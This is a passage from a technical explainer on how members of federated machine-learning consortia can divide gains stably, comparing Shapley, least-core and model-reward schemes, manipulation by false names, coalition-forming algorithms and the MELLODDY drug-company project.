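Stable divisions do exist. If A gets 60, B gets 35 and C gets 5, every possible breakaway group gets at least 5 more than it could earn by itself.

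C's Shapley payment is too high for stability because it includes credit for the 60 that C adds when it joins A alone, though C adds only 10 when it joins A and B together. Acharya and de Raaij state that if every member adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group within it, the core is not empty and contains the Shapley value. With training data, a member usually adds less to a larger group, because each addition of data improves the model less than the last.

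### When no division is stable

In a different version of the illustration, every pair of hospitals could earn 80 and all three together could earn 100. Each pair must get at least 80 combined to stay. Adding up the three pairs gives 240 but counts every hospital twice, so the three hospitals would need at least 120 in total. They have only 100, so the core is empty.

The least core contains the divisions that make the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. A computer can find it with a linear program:

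minimise e, subject to Σ xᵢ + e ≥ v(S) for every group S, and payments that add up to v(N)

Here the least core gives each hospital 33.3. A pair therefore gets 66.7, which is 13.3 less than it could earn by leaving together. The Shapley value gives the same payments, so a different rule would not help. The hospitals would stay together if a contract charged a departing pair more than 13.3, or if an outside sponsor added 20 to the total.

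The core is empty because of diminishing returns. A pair earns 40 per member, but the third hospital's data adds only 20 to total earnings, which lowers earnings per member to 33.3. When members are identical, a stable division exists only if no smaller group earns more per member than the full group. With three hospitals that earn nothing alone, a pair must therefore earn no more than two-thirds of what all three earn.

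### Measuring v in federated training

The most direct way to measure v is to train a separate model for every group of members and test each model on the same data. With n members there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, so ten members need 1,023 models, and each member takes part in 512 of the training runs. At an hour per run, this would take about six weeks on one system, which is feasible for a valuable project. Twenty members would need more than a million models.

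Even with ten members, noise can make Shapley values unreliable. Training involves random choices, so the same group can get a different score on a second run. Suppose ten hospitals' joint model scores 5 percentage points above a baseline, so the average Shapley value is 0.5 points. If each group's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, each Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Two hospitals with equally useful data could easily get 0.4 and 0.6.

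The least core can be even more sensitive to noise, because it depends on the groups with the strongest case for leaving. If every pair earns 80 but a noisy test measures A and B at 86, C's payment falls by 4 under the least core and by 2 under the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposes a rule designed to withstand such noise. The rule averages a member's contribution over all groups with equal weight, but the results don't add up to v(N), so they need rescaling before they can serve as payments.

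The members also have to agree on the test data. Sim and colleagues give the example of two hospitals, one that mostly wants accurate predictions for women and another that mostly wants them for young patients. Any mix of test patients favours one of them. A hospital with unusual patients may appear to contribute nothing, or even to do harm, if the test set contains few similar patients. Sim and colleagues avoid test data by measuring how much a group's data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters.

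A coordinator can value members' data without retraining by combining the updates that any subset of members sent in a round and testing the resulting model. With ten members, this takes up to 1,023 tests per round, one for each non-empty subset. *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (2023) describes GTG-Shapley, which rebuilds models from updates in this way. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) defines a federated Shapley value, which divides each round's change in performance among that round's participants.

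*Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the federated Shapley value gives a member nothing for rounds in which the coordinator did not select it. This matters less in cross-silo projects, where every member can usually take part in every round. A bigger problem for stability is that each round starts from a model that everyone has helped to train, so the estimates don't show what a group could achieve if it left and started again. That value is needed to check whether a division of the gain is in the core.

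The estimates also depend on how the coordinator combines the updates. Methods other than the usual weighted average can give members quite different shares, and no method is consistently the most accurate. In *FedRandom*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) expect the member with the smallest share to dispute the choice of method. They propose choosing a method at random in each round, repeating the whole training process and averaging the shares. With 30 repetitions, the shares varied less than those from eight fixed methods in 94% of 324 simulated settings, and their average was closer to the "true" contributions in 85%. However, the paper took dataset size as the true contribution, and a consortium that accepted that measure could count records instead of using FedRandom.

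Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator, rules out most of these calculations. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) works out what remains possible. A member knows its own update and the shared model before and after a round, so it can also test the old model plus its update and the new model minus its update. The member's *leave-one-out* score is the difference between the new model's score with its update and without it. Only the member can calculate this score, so it can lie about the result.

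Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two alternatives. *Fair-Private* averages the leave-one-out score with the improvement that a member's update makes to the old model, then rescales the results to add up to the total. It still relies on honest reporting. *Everybody-Else* calculates each member's score from figures the other members report about themselves. A member can't inflate its own score directly, but it could raise its share of a fixed total by reporting low figures that reduce the others' scores. In tests on medical images and CIFAR10, both methods ranked members more closely to the Shapley value ranking than leave-one-out did.

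### The case for the core

In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) object to the near-universal use of the Shapley value in machine learning. They argue for the core, which sets payments so that every group of data suppliers has a reason to stay, as competitive prices would. They also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divided money in market settings, while the evidence for the Shapley value was weaker.

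The least core often contains many divisions, so Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squared payments, which is the most equal. This division has all of the Shapley value's four properties except additivity. They consider this a small loss because a consortium can define v for the whole test set at once instead of adding up results for separate parts. In the illustration where the Shapley value was unstable, their rule gives exactly 60, 35 and 5.

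They also prove that a coordinator can approximate the least core from a random sample of groups. For a given precision, the sample has to grow only in proportion to the number of members. The guarantee covers most groups but not all, so the coordinator could fail to sample a group that has a good reason to leave. With ten members, the coordinator could check every group.

In their experiments, Yan and Procaccia treated individual records as the players. They ranked the records by value, removed the most or least valuable 5% at a time and retrained the model. When computing was limited, the least core identified important records at least as well as the Shapley value. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the work and found that the two methods performed similarly overall. The least core was better at finding valuable records,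 but on photographs of dogs and fish the advantage was only about 0.5% in accuracy.

Newer tests also give mixed results. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024), the Shapley value did better on data from a chatbot contest and the least core did better on other datasets. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) reports that a variant of the least core beat both the Shapley value and Yan and Procaccia's version in nearly all comparisons. These tests measure only how well a rule ranks records, and one that ranks them well may still pay organisations too little to keep them in the coalition.

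Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado doubt that such values are suitable for setting payments. Most records have values close to zero, and a second run can rank many of them differently. A hospital's whole dataset should be easier to value than a single record, but training is still noisy.

### A least-core payment mechanism

Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, apply the least core to payments between organisations. To avoid training a model for every group, they build groups up one member at a time:

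1. Start with one member and measure what it can earn alone.
2. Add another member and measure what the enlarged group can earn.
3. Stop enlarging the group if the new member added less than a threshold t₁, or if the group already earns within t₂ of what the full federation earns. Remove the new member and try another.
4. When no promising groups remain, solve the linear program for the groups measured so far.

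They tested the mechanism on simulated intrusion detection, with a cloud provider, an online shop, a university and a bank that each see different kinds of cyberattack. Profit was proportional to the model's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Payment by data volume would have given the cloud provider 48% of the profit, although much of its data was redundant. The leave-one-out method paid the bank more than the university. The least core paid the university more than the bank, because the university and the cloud provider could train a fairly good model without the others, scoring 0.70, while the bank alone scored only 0.28.

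Ni and colleagues then divided each organisation into four, which made 16 members. A full calculation would have required 65,534 models besides the one for the whole federation. With both thresholds at 0.1, the mechanism needed 97. These counts don't measure how close the payments come to the exact least core. The shortcut also relies on diminishing returns. If three members could earn something only when all three were present, the mechanism would discard every pair and never test the three together.

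A second test compared the least core with the Shapley value. Three medical units, each holding different facts about the same patients, trained a model to detect heart disease. Profit was proportional to the model's recall, the share of sick patients it finds.

| | Demographics unit | General clinic | Cardiology unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall when training alone | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.821 |
| Least-core payment | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.464 |
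| Shapley payment | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.429 |

The least core gives the cardiology unit a larger share, which Ni and colleagues consider more sensible because its tests are the most relevant to heart disease. But it also gives every unit 0.357 less than the recall it would achieve alone, because the joint model's recall is 0.857 while the three separate scores add up to 1.93. All three units should therefore leave if recall were money to be divided among them.

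The problem comes from dividing recall as if it were money. If every unit could use the joint model, each would have a recall of 0.857, which is better than it has alone, and none would have a reason to leave. The intrusion example has the same problem. Ni and colleagues treat the university and the cloud provider as a powerful partnership, but their separate scores of 0.46 and 0.49 add up to more than the 0.70 they achieve together. Before a consortium uses the mechanism, it needs to estimate how much money each group would earn from its model.

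### Payment in models of differing quality

In Sim and colleagues' scheme for paying members in models, the most valuable contributor gets the best model and the others get weaker versions. If φᵢ is member i's Shapley value and φ* is the highest Shapley value of any member, member i's model is worth

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(N)

The members choose ρ, a number from 0 to 1. Rewards are proportional to the Shapley values when ρ is 1, and everyone gets the best model when ρ is 0. Lower values of ρ help the members that contributed less without making the top contributor's model worse.

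Rewarding members in strict proportion to their Shapley values can leave a member worse off than it would be alone. In Sim and colleagues' example, one member's data is worth 7, another's is worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3. Under strict proportionality (ρ = 1), the first member gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it could achieve alone. The second member gains from joining only if ρ is below about 0.92. At ρ = 0.5, its model is worth 8 × (3/5)^0.5 ≈ 6.2.

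Stability also works differently, because models can be copied. Suppose the 90, 60 and 100 in the example where the Shapley value was unstable were the values of models. With ρ = 1, A would get a model worth 100, B one worth 48.6 and C one worth 22.9. B would want to leave with A, but A would lose by leaving because it already has the best model. In the case where every pair can achieve 80, all three hospitals get a model worth 100, so no pair wants to leave.

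The weaker members can still have a reason to leave together. In a test by Sim and colleagues, one member had data from the whole range of an input, while two others had data from opposite halves of it. Those two could have trained a good model together, so ρ had to be below 1 for the grand coalition to be stable.

To produce a weaker model, a trusted central party trains on the member's own data plus the other members' data with random noise added. It adjusts the noise until the model has the right value. The member's own data stays intact, so the member gains nothing by training on it again. But members have to give the central party their data. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) applies the same formula when members alter their data to protect privacy before anyone else sees it. Accuracy shaping also uses weaker models, but it ties their quality to a schedule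 announced in advance.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) suggests measuring proportional improvements instead of absolute ones. A member that raises a model's value from 10 to 20 would then get more credit than one that raises it from 80 to 95. This favours members that are useful to partners with weak models.

### Splitting, copying and misreporting

When payments depend on measured value, members have a reason to manipulate the measurement. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe a case with two members, A and B, whose data is worth 1 when combined and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each member ½. Suppose A registers as two members, each with half of its data, and the model works only with all the data. All three members are now essential, so each gets ⅓ and A receives ⅔ in total.

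Copying can have the same effect. Suppose A and B hold interchangeable data, and either dataset is enough to earn 1. Each gets ½. If A submits a copy under a second name, three interchangeable members get ⅓ each, so A again collects ⅔. The least core gives the same payments in both cases.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both pay every registered member its exact Shapley value and prevent all gains from registering under false names. In their simulation of eight data providers, a provider that split itself into three identities raised its total payment by 60%. When it also duplicated records, its total payment rose by 74%.

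The proposed remedy is to group copies and near-copies and calculate the Shapley value for the groups instead of the registered names. This reduced the payment for splitting and duplicating records to 96% of the payment for honest participation. It did nothing against a provider that divided its records without copying any, because there were no similar records to connect the false names. Loose matching made that problem worse by grouping the data of unrelated providers. Matching also requires access to the records or summaries of them.

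In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call splitting one provider into several a "shell company attack" and propose a valuation that removes the gain from it. Burnat and Davidson note that this protects against dividing a fixed dataset, but not against adding copies or synthetic variants. In a small consortium, contracts can provide much of the protection. The coordinator can check who owns each applicant and treat subsidiaries as one member. Each extra member also needs its own legal review and installation, while the gain from each further split shrinks.

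A member can also cheat while the coordinator is measuring v. A hospital could train the final model honestly but use better data in the extra runs that determine its value. If the coordinator values parts of a dataset separately, the hospital could sabotage the runs that leave out some of its data to make the missing data look essential. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, found that such cheating could raise a member's Shapley value by up to 210%. They propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is a member's best strategy. Methods that reuse the updates from the main training need no extra runs, so they don't allow this cheating.

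### Which members each rule attracts

Another invented example shows how the rules treat different kinds of member. Of four hospitals, a data-rich one has 6,000 records, a redundant one has 3,000, a small one has 200 and an unusual one has 800. Together they could earn 90 from services for different groups of patients. Of this, 40 comes from patients covered by both the data-rich and redundant hospitals, 10 from patients covered by both the data-rich and small hospitals, 10 from patients covered only by the data-rich hospital, and 30 from patients covered only by the unusual hospital.

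| | Data-rich | Redundant | Small | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings alone | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Payment by number of records | 54 | 27 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Least core, most equal version | 35 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Value of model received, ρ = 1 | 90 | 51.4 | 12.9 | 77.1 |
| Value of model received, ρ = 0.5 | 90 | 68.0 | 34.0 | 83.3 |

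No division of the money can satisfy everyone, because the hospitals could earn 140 separately and have only 90 to share. (The 140 assumes that hospitals serving the same patients wouldn't take income from each other. If they would, their alternatives are worse and the coalition is easier to hold together.)

*Data-rich members* do best when payment depends on the number of records. The Shapley value and the least core reduce their share if others have similar data. With model rewards, the data-rich hospital gets the best model whatever ρ is, so it has a reason to join unless it competes with the others.

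*Redundant members* gain from the Shapley value, which gives the redundant hospital 20 even though the coalition would earn just as much without it. All of that 20 comes from the data-rich hospital's share, so the data-rich hospital would do better to refuse the redundant one entry. Leave-one-out gives the redundant hospital nothing, but it would also give nothing to either of two hospitals with identical data, even if the coalition needed one of them.

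*Small members* get little under most of the rules for dividing money. The least core gives the small hospital 10, as much as it could earn alone, because it and the redundant hospital could leave together. Model rewards with a low ρ are much more attractive to the small hospital, because it then receives a model worth more than three times the one it could train alone.

Members with unusual data lose most when payment depends on the number of records, and gain most from leave-one-out valuation because no other member can replace them. In this example, the Shapley value gives the unusual member exactly what it could earn alone, so even a small joining cost would keep it out. Every rule based on measured value depends on test data that include this member's patients.

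With ρ = 1, every hospital receives a better model than it would have by working alone, but the coalition is still unstable because the redundant, small and unusual hospitals could leave together and each have a model worth 80. Reducing ρ to about 0.76 or less removes their incentive to do so.

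## Experiments with simulated organisations

By simulating organisations, researchers can measure some of the payoffs that the mathematical models only calculate. The researchers program each simulated member's goal, which is usually just to obtain a more accurate model.

### How researchers build a simulated federation

Many of these experiments have between four and ten members and use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers make the members' data differ by either giving each member photographs from only two classes or splitting every class among the members in random, uneven proportions. They create rivals by deciding at random whether each pair of members competes. Ten members form 45 pairs, so a 20% chance of rivalry produces about nine pairs of rivals.

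The method under test then forms coalitions or distributes rewards. The researchers compare the members' average accuracy with baselines such as training alone and federated averaging (FedAvg), which gives every member the same model.

Giving each member only two classes of data puts FedAvg at a disadvantage. A model trained on only two classes can't label more than 20% of a ten-class test set correctly. Members that train alone score above 80%, so the researchers must be testing each member only on its own two classes. Under that test, a member gains nothing from a model that also recognises the other eight. A hospital that wants its model to work on unfamiliar patients would value the shared model more.

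Some experiments use eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many US hospitals, and treat each hospital's records as one member's data. The differences between members' data are real, but the hospitals took no part in the decisions about coalitions.

### A graph of who benefits from whom

An organisation may need data from only a few of the others. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning*, record these needs in a *benefit graph*, which has an arrow from each helpful member to the member it helps. Here is an example like theirs, with six hospitals:

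| Hospital | Needs data from |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | A |
| D | B and E |
| E | F |
| F | E |

Their algorithm turns the graph into coalitions:

1. For each hospital, find the smallest set of partners that gives it its best possible model, and draw the arrows.
2. Find the largest sets in which a path of arrows leads from every hospital to every other. These are A, B and C; E and F; and D by itself.
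3. Make a set into a coalition if none of its members needs anyone outside it. A, B and C qualify, and so do E and F. D does not, because it needs B and E.
4. Remove the new coalitions, work out whom the remaining hospitals now need, and repeat. Only D is left, so it trains alone.

The procedure never gets stuck. If every set depended on another, following the dependencies would eventually lead in a circle, and the sets in that circle would have been a single set in step 2.

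The result is core-stable, because every hospital except D already has its best possible model and D can't form a group by itself. It is not Nash stable, because D would gain by joining A, B and C. Those three would be no worse off, since each member has a personalised model and can ignore D's data. However, Cui and colleagues assume that a coalition turns away anyone who brings it nothing.

Under this assumption, all cooperation can end. Suppose all the hospitals have the same kind of patients, and each hospital's dataset contains all the records of the next smaller one. The largest hospital learns nothing from the others and leaves. The second largest could have learned only from the largest, so it leaves too, and so on until everyone trains alone.

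Drawing the graph takes the most computation, because with ten members, each has 512 possible sets of partners. To avoid testing every set, Cui and colleagues train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that produces the parameters of another model. It takes a list of weights, one per member, and produces a model that prioritises the members according to those weights. For each hospital, the method searches for the weights that work best on validation data, the records that the hospital kept out of training. If the best weights for A are 0.7 for itself, 0.3 for B and zero for everyone else, then A needs only B. In a test with six members and artificial data, this search found the same graph as training a model for every possible set.

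Which coalitions formed depended heavily on the data. In the artificial test, members with 2,000 samples each and similar data formed two groups of three. When they had 20,000 samples each and less similar data, they all trained alone, as the model-sharing game would predict. On CIFAR-10, with two classes per member, all ten joined the grand coalition. Their average accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 86.5% when training alone and 51.4% under FedAvg.

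When members can't pay each other, a coalition can fail to form even if one member would gain much more accuracy than the other would lose. In a test on census records, one member had more than 30,000 records of people without doctorates, and the other had about 500 records of people with doctorates. Training together raised the small member's accuracy in predicting income from 66.9% to 77.0% but lowered the large member's from 83.5% to 82.8%, so the large member refused. A modest payment from the small member might have persuaded it to join.

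Cui and colleagues also tried to predict deaths at ten eICU hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance (here in per cent) that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The averages of their results are:

| Arrangement | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 66.4 |
| FedAvg with all ten | 69.6 |
| Coalitions from the algorithm | 70.1 |
| Personalised models that draw on all ten | 75.9 |

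The algorithm put two hospitals in one coalition and seven in another. The tenth, a tiny clinic that could not help any of the others, scored 70.0 alone but would have scored 83.3 with everyone's help. Letting hospitals refuse to help others lowered scores by almost six points on average. These figures are rough because five of the hospitals had only about 100 records each and more than 90% of all records had the same outcome, so a few patients can change a small hospital's score a lot.

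Cui and colleagues acknowledge that members of a real consortium would have to agree to train together before anyone could know who benefits from whom. They suggest that an impartial third party, such as an industry association, could run the trial training and then announce the coalitions. *Voronoi-grid-based Pareto Front Learning and Its Application to Collaborative Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a different way to estimate the graph of these benefits, but it also requires training on all members' data first.

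### Keeping rivals apart

*FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that no member may help a rival, even indirectly. Suppose A and D compete in the six-hospital example. A does not help D directly, but A's data improves C's model, C's updates improve B's model, and B's updates improve D's.

The FedCompetitors algorithm goes through the members, starting with those that could help the others most. It gives each member its most useful partners first and skips any link that would complete a path between rivals. In the example, D comes last and can get help from E but not from B. D gives E nothing in return, which Cui and colleagues' method would not allow.

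The coordinator relies on the members to name their rivals, and Tan and colleagues assume the members are honest. In the example, A could falsely name D as a rival without losing any help itself, so nothing discourages a false report.

In an artificial test with eight members, four had 2,000 samples each and four had 100. The small members were harmed when a coalition turned away members that brought it nothing. With Cui and colleagues' method, they had errors of about 1.2, worse than the roughly 0.8 they had alone. FedCompetitors reduced their errors to about 0.14. The large members had errors of about 0.15 under both methods, so letting the small ones in did not make them noticeably less accurate.

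On CIFAR-10, with ten members each holding two classes of images and a 20% chance of rivalry, average accuracy was 91.3% with FedCompetitors, 87.8% with Cui and colleagues' method and 86.5% when members trained alone. FedCompetitors' 3.5-point lead over Cui and colleagues' method is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's result.

FedCompetitors still allows free-riding. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, propose FedEgoists, which keeps the ban on helping rivals and adds that a member may receive help only if it also helps somebody. Their algorithm works in three stages:

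1. Divide the members into groups without rivals.
2. Within each group, find the sets whose members are all connected by paths of arrows, as Cui and colleagues do.
3. Merge sets when this brings someone more help without breaking either rule.

D would train alone again because it helps nobody. If D could help F, it would belong with E and F. The rule does not require a member to help the partner that helped it, or to contribute much. Two hospitals that help each other slightly could join a much stronger coalition without contributing anything to it.

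Chen and colleagues prove that no set of final coalitions could merge and make anyone better off without breaking the rules. This guarantee is weaker than core stability. Suppose A and C are rivals, and B can train with either but prefers C. If A and B train together and C trains alone, the guarantee holds, because a merger would put the two rivals in one coalition. But the arrangement is not core stable, because B and C would both gain by training together instead.

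The experiments compared FedEgoists with nine baselines, using ten members, two datasets, two ways of splitting the data and five levels of rivalry. In one split of CIFAR-100, each member received 20 of the 100 classes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for three of the five levels.

| Data | Alone | Best collaborative baseline at any level | FedEgoists, 5% rivalry | FedEgoists, 20% rivalry | FedEgoists, 40% rivalry |
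|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven shares | 61.6 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes each | 46.2 | 44.4 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven shares | 30.3 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 32.9 | 34.2 |

Training alone beat all eight collaborative baselines in all 20 settings. FedEgoists beat training alone in 19 of them, but its average lead across all 20 was only 1.6 points. A company could easily decide that this gain isn't worth a legal review and a software installation. The comparison also leaves out the closest alternatives, FedCompetitors and Cui and colleagues' full method.

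More rivalry did not make FedEgoists less accurate, although it left members with fewer possible partners. When each member had two classes of CIFAR-10 images, FedAvg's accuracy rose from 36.9% at the lowest level of rivalry to 58.5% at the highest, probably because smaller groups contained fewer conflicting datasets. Losing a partner often did no harm in these tests, so they are a poor guide to industries where partners have data that a company badly needs.

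Both research groups also used eICU data from ten hospitals and assumed the same three rivalries among the five large ones. FedCompetitors raised the average AUC from 63.5 when hospitals trained alone to 82.3, and every hospital gained. FedEgoists raised it from 58.0 to 74.8, but one small hospital scored 56.9 in its coalition and 68.0 when it trained alone. That hospital should leave if those figures are reliable, but its score for training alone had a standard deviation of 33 points. The scores for training alone differ between the two experiments, so the results don't show which method is better.

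Both methods estimate the benefit graph with a hypernetwork trained on all members' data, so neither fully protects rivals during this step. A bank must help train a model alongside its competitors before the coordinator can separate them, and it would have to trust the coordinator not to release that model.

### Paying members for each partner

The graph methods involve no payments. In the 2026 study that defines a coalition's surplus W(S), Hasan analyses and tests a scheme in which the coordinator sets a value vᵢⱼ for every pair of members. Each of the two receives that amount, after its own costs, when they are in the same coalition. Member i's payoff is therefore

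Uᵢ(S) = Σ vᵢⱼ, summed over the other members j of S

A negative value means the two organisations are a bad match. Both members of each pair receive the full value, so to stay within its budget, the coordinator must choose values such that, for every possible coalition S, twice the sum of the pair values is at most W(S).

Suppose the value is 3 for the pair A and B, 1 for A and C, and −2 for B and C. If all three train together, A gets 4, B gets 1 and C gets −1. C gains 1 by leaving, and the total of the pair values inside coalitions also rises, from 2 to 3. A and B now get 3 each, and none of the three would gain by moving.

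Whenever a member moves, the total changes by exactly the amount that member gains. Members that move only when they gain must therefore end up in a Nash-stable arrangement, as in Hasan's 2021 version of the scheme.

If existing members can refuse a newcomer, the moves still end in an individually stable arrangement. A member accepts a newcomer whenever the pair value between them is not negative. If A and C were training together, B would gain 1 by joining them, but C would lose 2 and refuse. In the worst case, the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of members.

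A stable arrangement can still waste most of the possible surplus. Suppose two members produce a surplus of ½ each when they work alone and 100 together, but the coordinator has set their pair value at −1. They stay apart, and a surplus of 99 is lost. The coordinator can limit the loss by passing on more of the surplus. If it keeps a fraction δ of the surplus in the best arrangement and passes on the rest, at least one stable arrangement produces at least a fraction 1 − δ of the maximum surplus.

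Hasan tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with four members, each holding 800 to 3,200 images in uneven mixes of classes. Four members can form 15 coalitions. Hasan trained each coalition 25 times in each of five random versions of the experiment, for a total of 1,875 runs. A coalition's benefit depended on its number of members and on how far its accuracy exceeded 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

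In the main setting, stability did not reduce the estimated surplus, because the members reached the arrangement with the highest estimated surplus in all five versions, after at most four moves. The surplus averaged 20.7, compared with 15.3 for the grand coalition and 20.1 when everyone trained alone. The gain over training alone was small because few coalitions were useful. The best arrangement was for all four members to train alone in three versions and for only two of them to pair up in the other two.

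In a second setting, costs were the same but accuracy was worth a fifth as much. In two of the five versions, one member's costs exceeded its benefit even when it worked alone, so the scheme could not start. In the other three, the best stable arrangement produced 4%, 18% and 22.5% less surplus than the best arrangement overall. These losses are uncertain, because the best arrangement often changed when Hasan resampled the results.

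The experiment gives stronger evidence against dividing the surplus equally. Under that rule, three of the five versions of the main setting had no Nash-stable arrangement, and the members switched coalitions indefinitely. Such cycles can therefore arise with measured accuracies as well as in invented examples.

The coordinator kept most of the surplus. When everyone worked alone, it paid members just enough to cover their costs and kept the rest. In the two versions with a pair, it kept 92% and 96%. Members accepted this because the model sets the payoff from working alone at zero. A hospital that can use its own model has a better alternative and would demand more. Hasan tried much higher limits on payments, which reduced the coordinator's share to just over half. But in one version, the members then settled on an arrangement that produced about 15% less than the best one.

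The scheme also needs good estimates of the pair values. With five training runs per coalition, Hasan got the sign right for 27 of 30 pairs. Checking whether two members' updates point in a similar direction takes less computation, but it got only 18 pairs right and wrongly rated the other 12 as good matches. Training every coalition is feasible for four members, but ten members can be divided into coalitions in 115,975 ways.

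### Tests of contribution-based rewards

Other experiments keep all the members in one federation and test whether those that contribute more receive better models. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021) have the coordinator estimate each member's Shapley value by comparing the direction of the member's update with that of the combined update. The closer the match, the more of the combined update the member may download. The comparison needs no test data, so the members don't have to agree on whose patients' data to include.

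A member whose updates closely match the rest does not necessarily make a useful contribution. A hospital with unusual patients will probably send updates that point away from the others, even if it is the coalition's only source of such data. Hasan's poor results with update directions are another reason for caution, although they concern pairs of members.

Researchers usually judge such rewards by how closely they follow contributions. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) defines fairness as the correlation between contributions and rewards, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. If three members contribute 1, 2 and 10, rewards of 2, 4 and 20 have a correlation of 1, and rewards of 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of about 0.91.

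But correlation ignores the size of the differences between models. Models with accuracies of 80.1%, 80.2% and 81.0% would also have a correlation of 1 with those contributions, although the largest contributor's model is less than one point better than the smallest's. *FedSAC* (2024) argues that earlier schemes, including Xu and colleagues', differentiate too little between members, and gives members different parts of the full model instead. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) argues that FedSAC needs to know in advance how well each member would do alone, which may be unrealistic, and that it may still neglect good data that differs from everyone else's.

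The correlation also doesn't show whether a member gains by taking part. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, found that in continuous training, contribution-based rewards widen the gap between well-resourced and weaker members. The well-resourced members receive better models, and the weaker ones have less reason to join. They therefore designed rewards that become more equal over time.

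Newer comparisons show that results depend heavily on how contribution is measured. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a measure based on how varied a member's updates are, using photographs, handwriting and skin images. The scores correlated strongly with the accuracy that members achieved alone. Weighting the members' updates by these scores also made the shared model more accurate, though often only modestly. But the accuracy a member achieves alone is a questionable measure of its contribution, because a hospital whose data duplicates a partner's can do well by itself and still add nothing to the coalition.

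*On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) compares two kinds of contribution score in a test with very unequal datasets. One closely followed the amount of data each member had, while the other, GTG-Shapley, gave most members between 0.18 and 0.22. A consortium that paid by the first score would reward its largest member generously, whereas one that used GTG-Shapley would pay most members nearly the same amount.

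A member's measured contribution also depends on the goal. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, estimated how much each member contributed to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and its equal treatment of demographic groups. No member was best at all three, and the scores were largely unrelated. Members with different goals could therefore disagree about payments even if they trusted every measurement.

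### Decisions by people

In all these experiments, the simulated members follow the rules. The tiny clinic accepts that it must train alone, and the large hospitals never admit it out of goodwill or at a health ministry's request. A real company told to leave a coalition might sue or offer money to stay. The experiments can show that an algorithm keeps rivals apart or that a payment rule removes the incentive to move, but not that managers would rank coalitions by accuracy or join one for a 1.6-point gain.

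Laboratory experiments could test some of this by having participants play the hospitals in the six-member example and decide whom to admit, with payoffs in real money. There appears to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to join a federated coalition.

The closest work concerns individuals. *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023) describes an experiment by ETH Zurich's Decision Science Laboratory in which participants chose how much of their smartphone data to share in 64 scenarios. Organisations had confirmed in writing their interest in the data, so the choices had real consequences. The dataset has responses from 73 participants for all the experimental conditions. The participants decided about their own privacy, though, and did not have to weigh a rival's gain or persuade a board.

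## Drug companies that train models together

Drug companies compete, and their laboratory records would show rivals what they are working on, but two groups of them have trained models together. MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 with ten companies and European public funding. The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, which the Berlin company Apheris runs, completed its first project with five companies and has started a second with four.

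### MELLODDY, 2019 to 2022

The project started with 17 partners, according to NVIDIA, whose chips it used. Ten were drug companies, including Amgen, Bayer, GSK, Novartis and Janssen Pharmaceutica, part of Johnson & Johnson. The rest included universities and start-ups. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European research programme, gave the partners a grant.

The project leader, Hugo Ceulemans, said it takes an average of 13 years and almost $2 billion to bring a drug to market. A model that predicts how a molecule will behave lets chemists drop poor candidates before they make and test them. More data would improve the predictions, but each company wanted to keep its own data secret.

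The companies also ran different *assays*, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or harms liver cells. Two companies may test for the same effect with different methods and different cut-offs, so their results don't fit into one table. MELLODDY dealt with this by splitting the model in two. All the companies shared the first layers of a neural network, and each kept a private output layer for its own assays. Company k's prediction for assay t on molecule x is

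prediction = f( wₖₜ · h(x; θ) )

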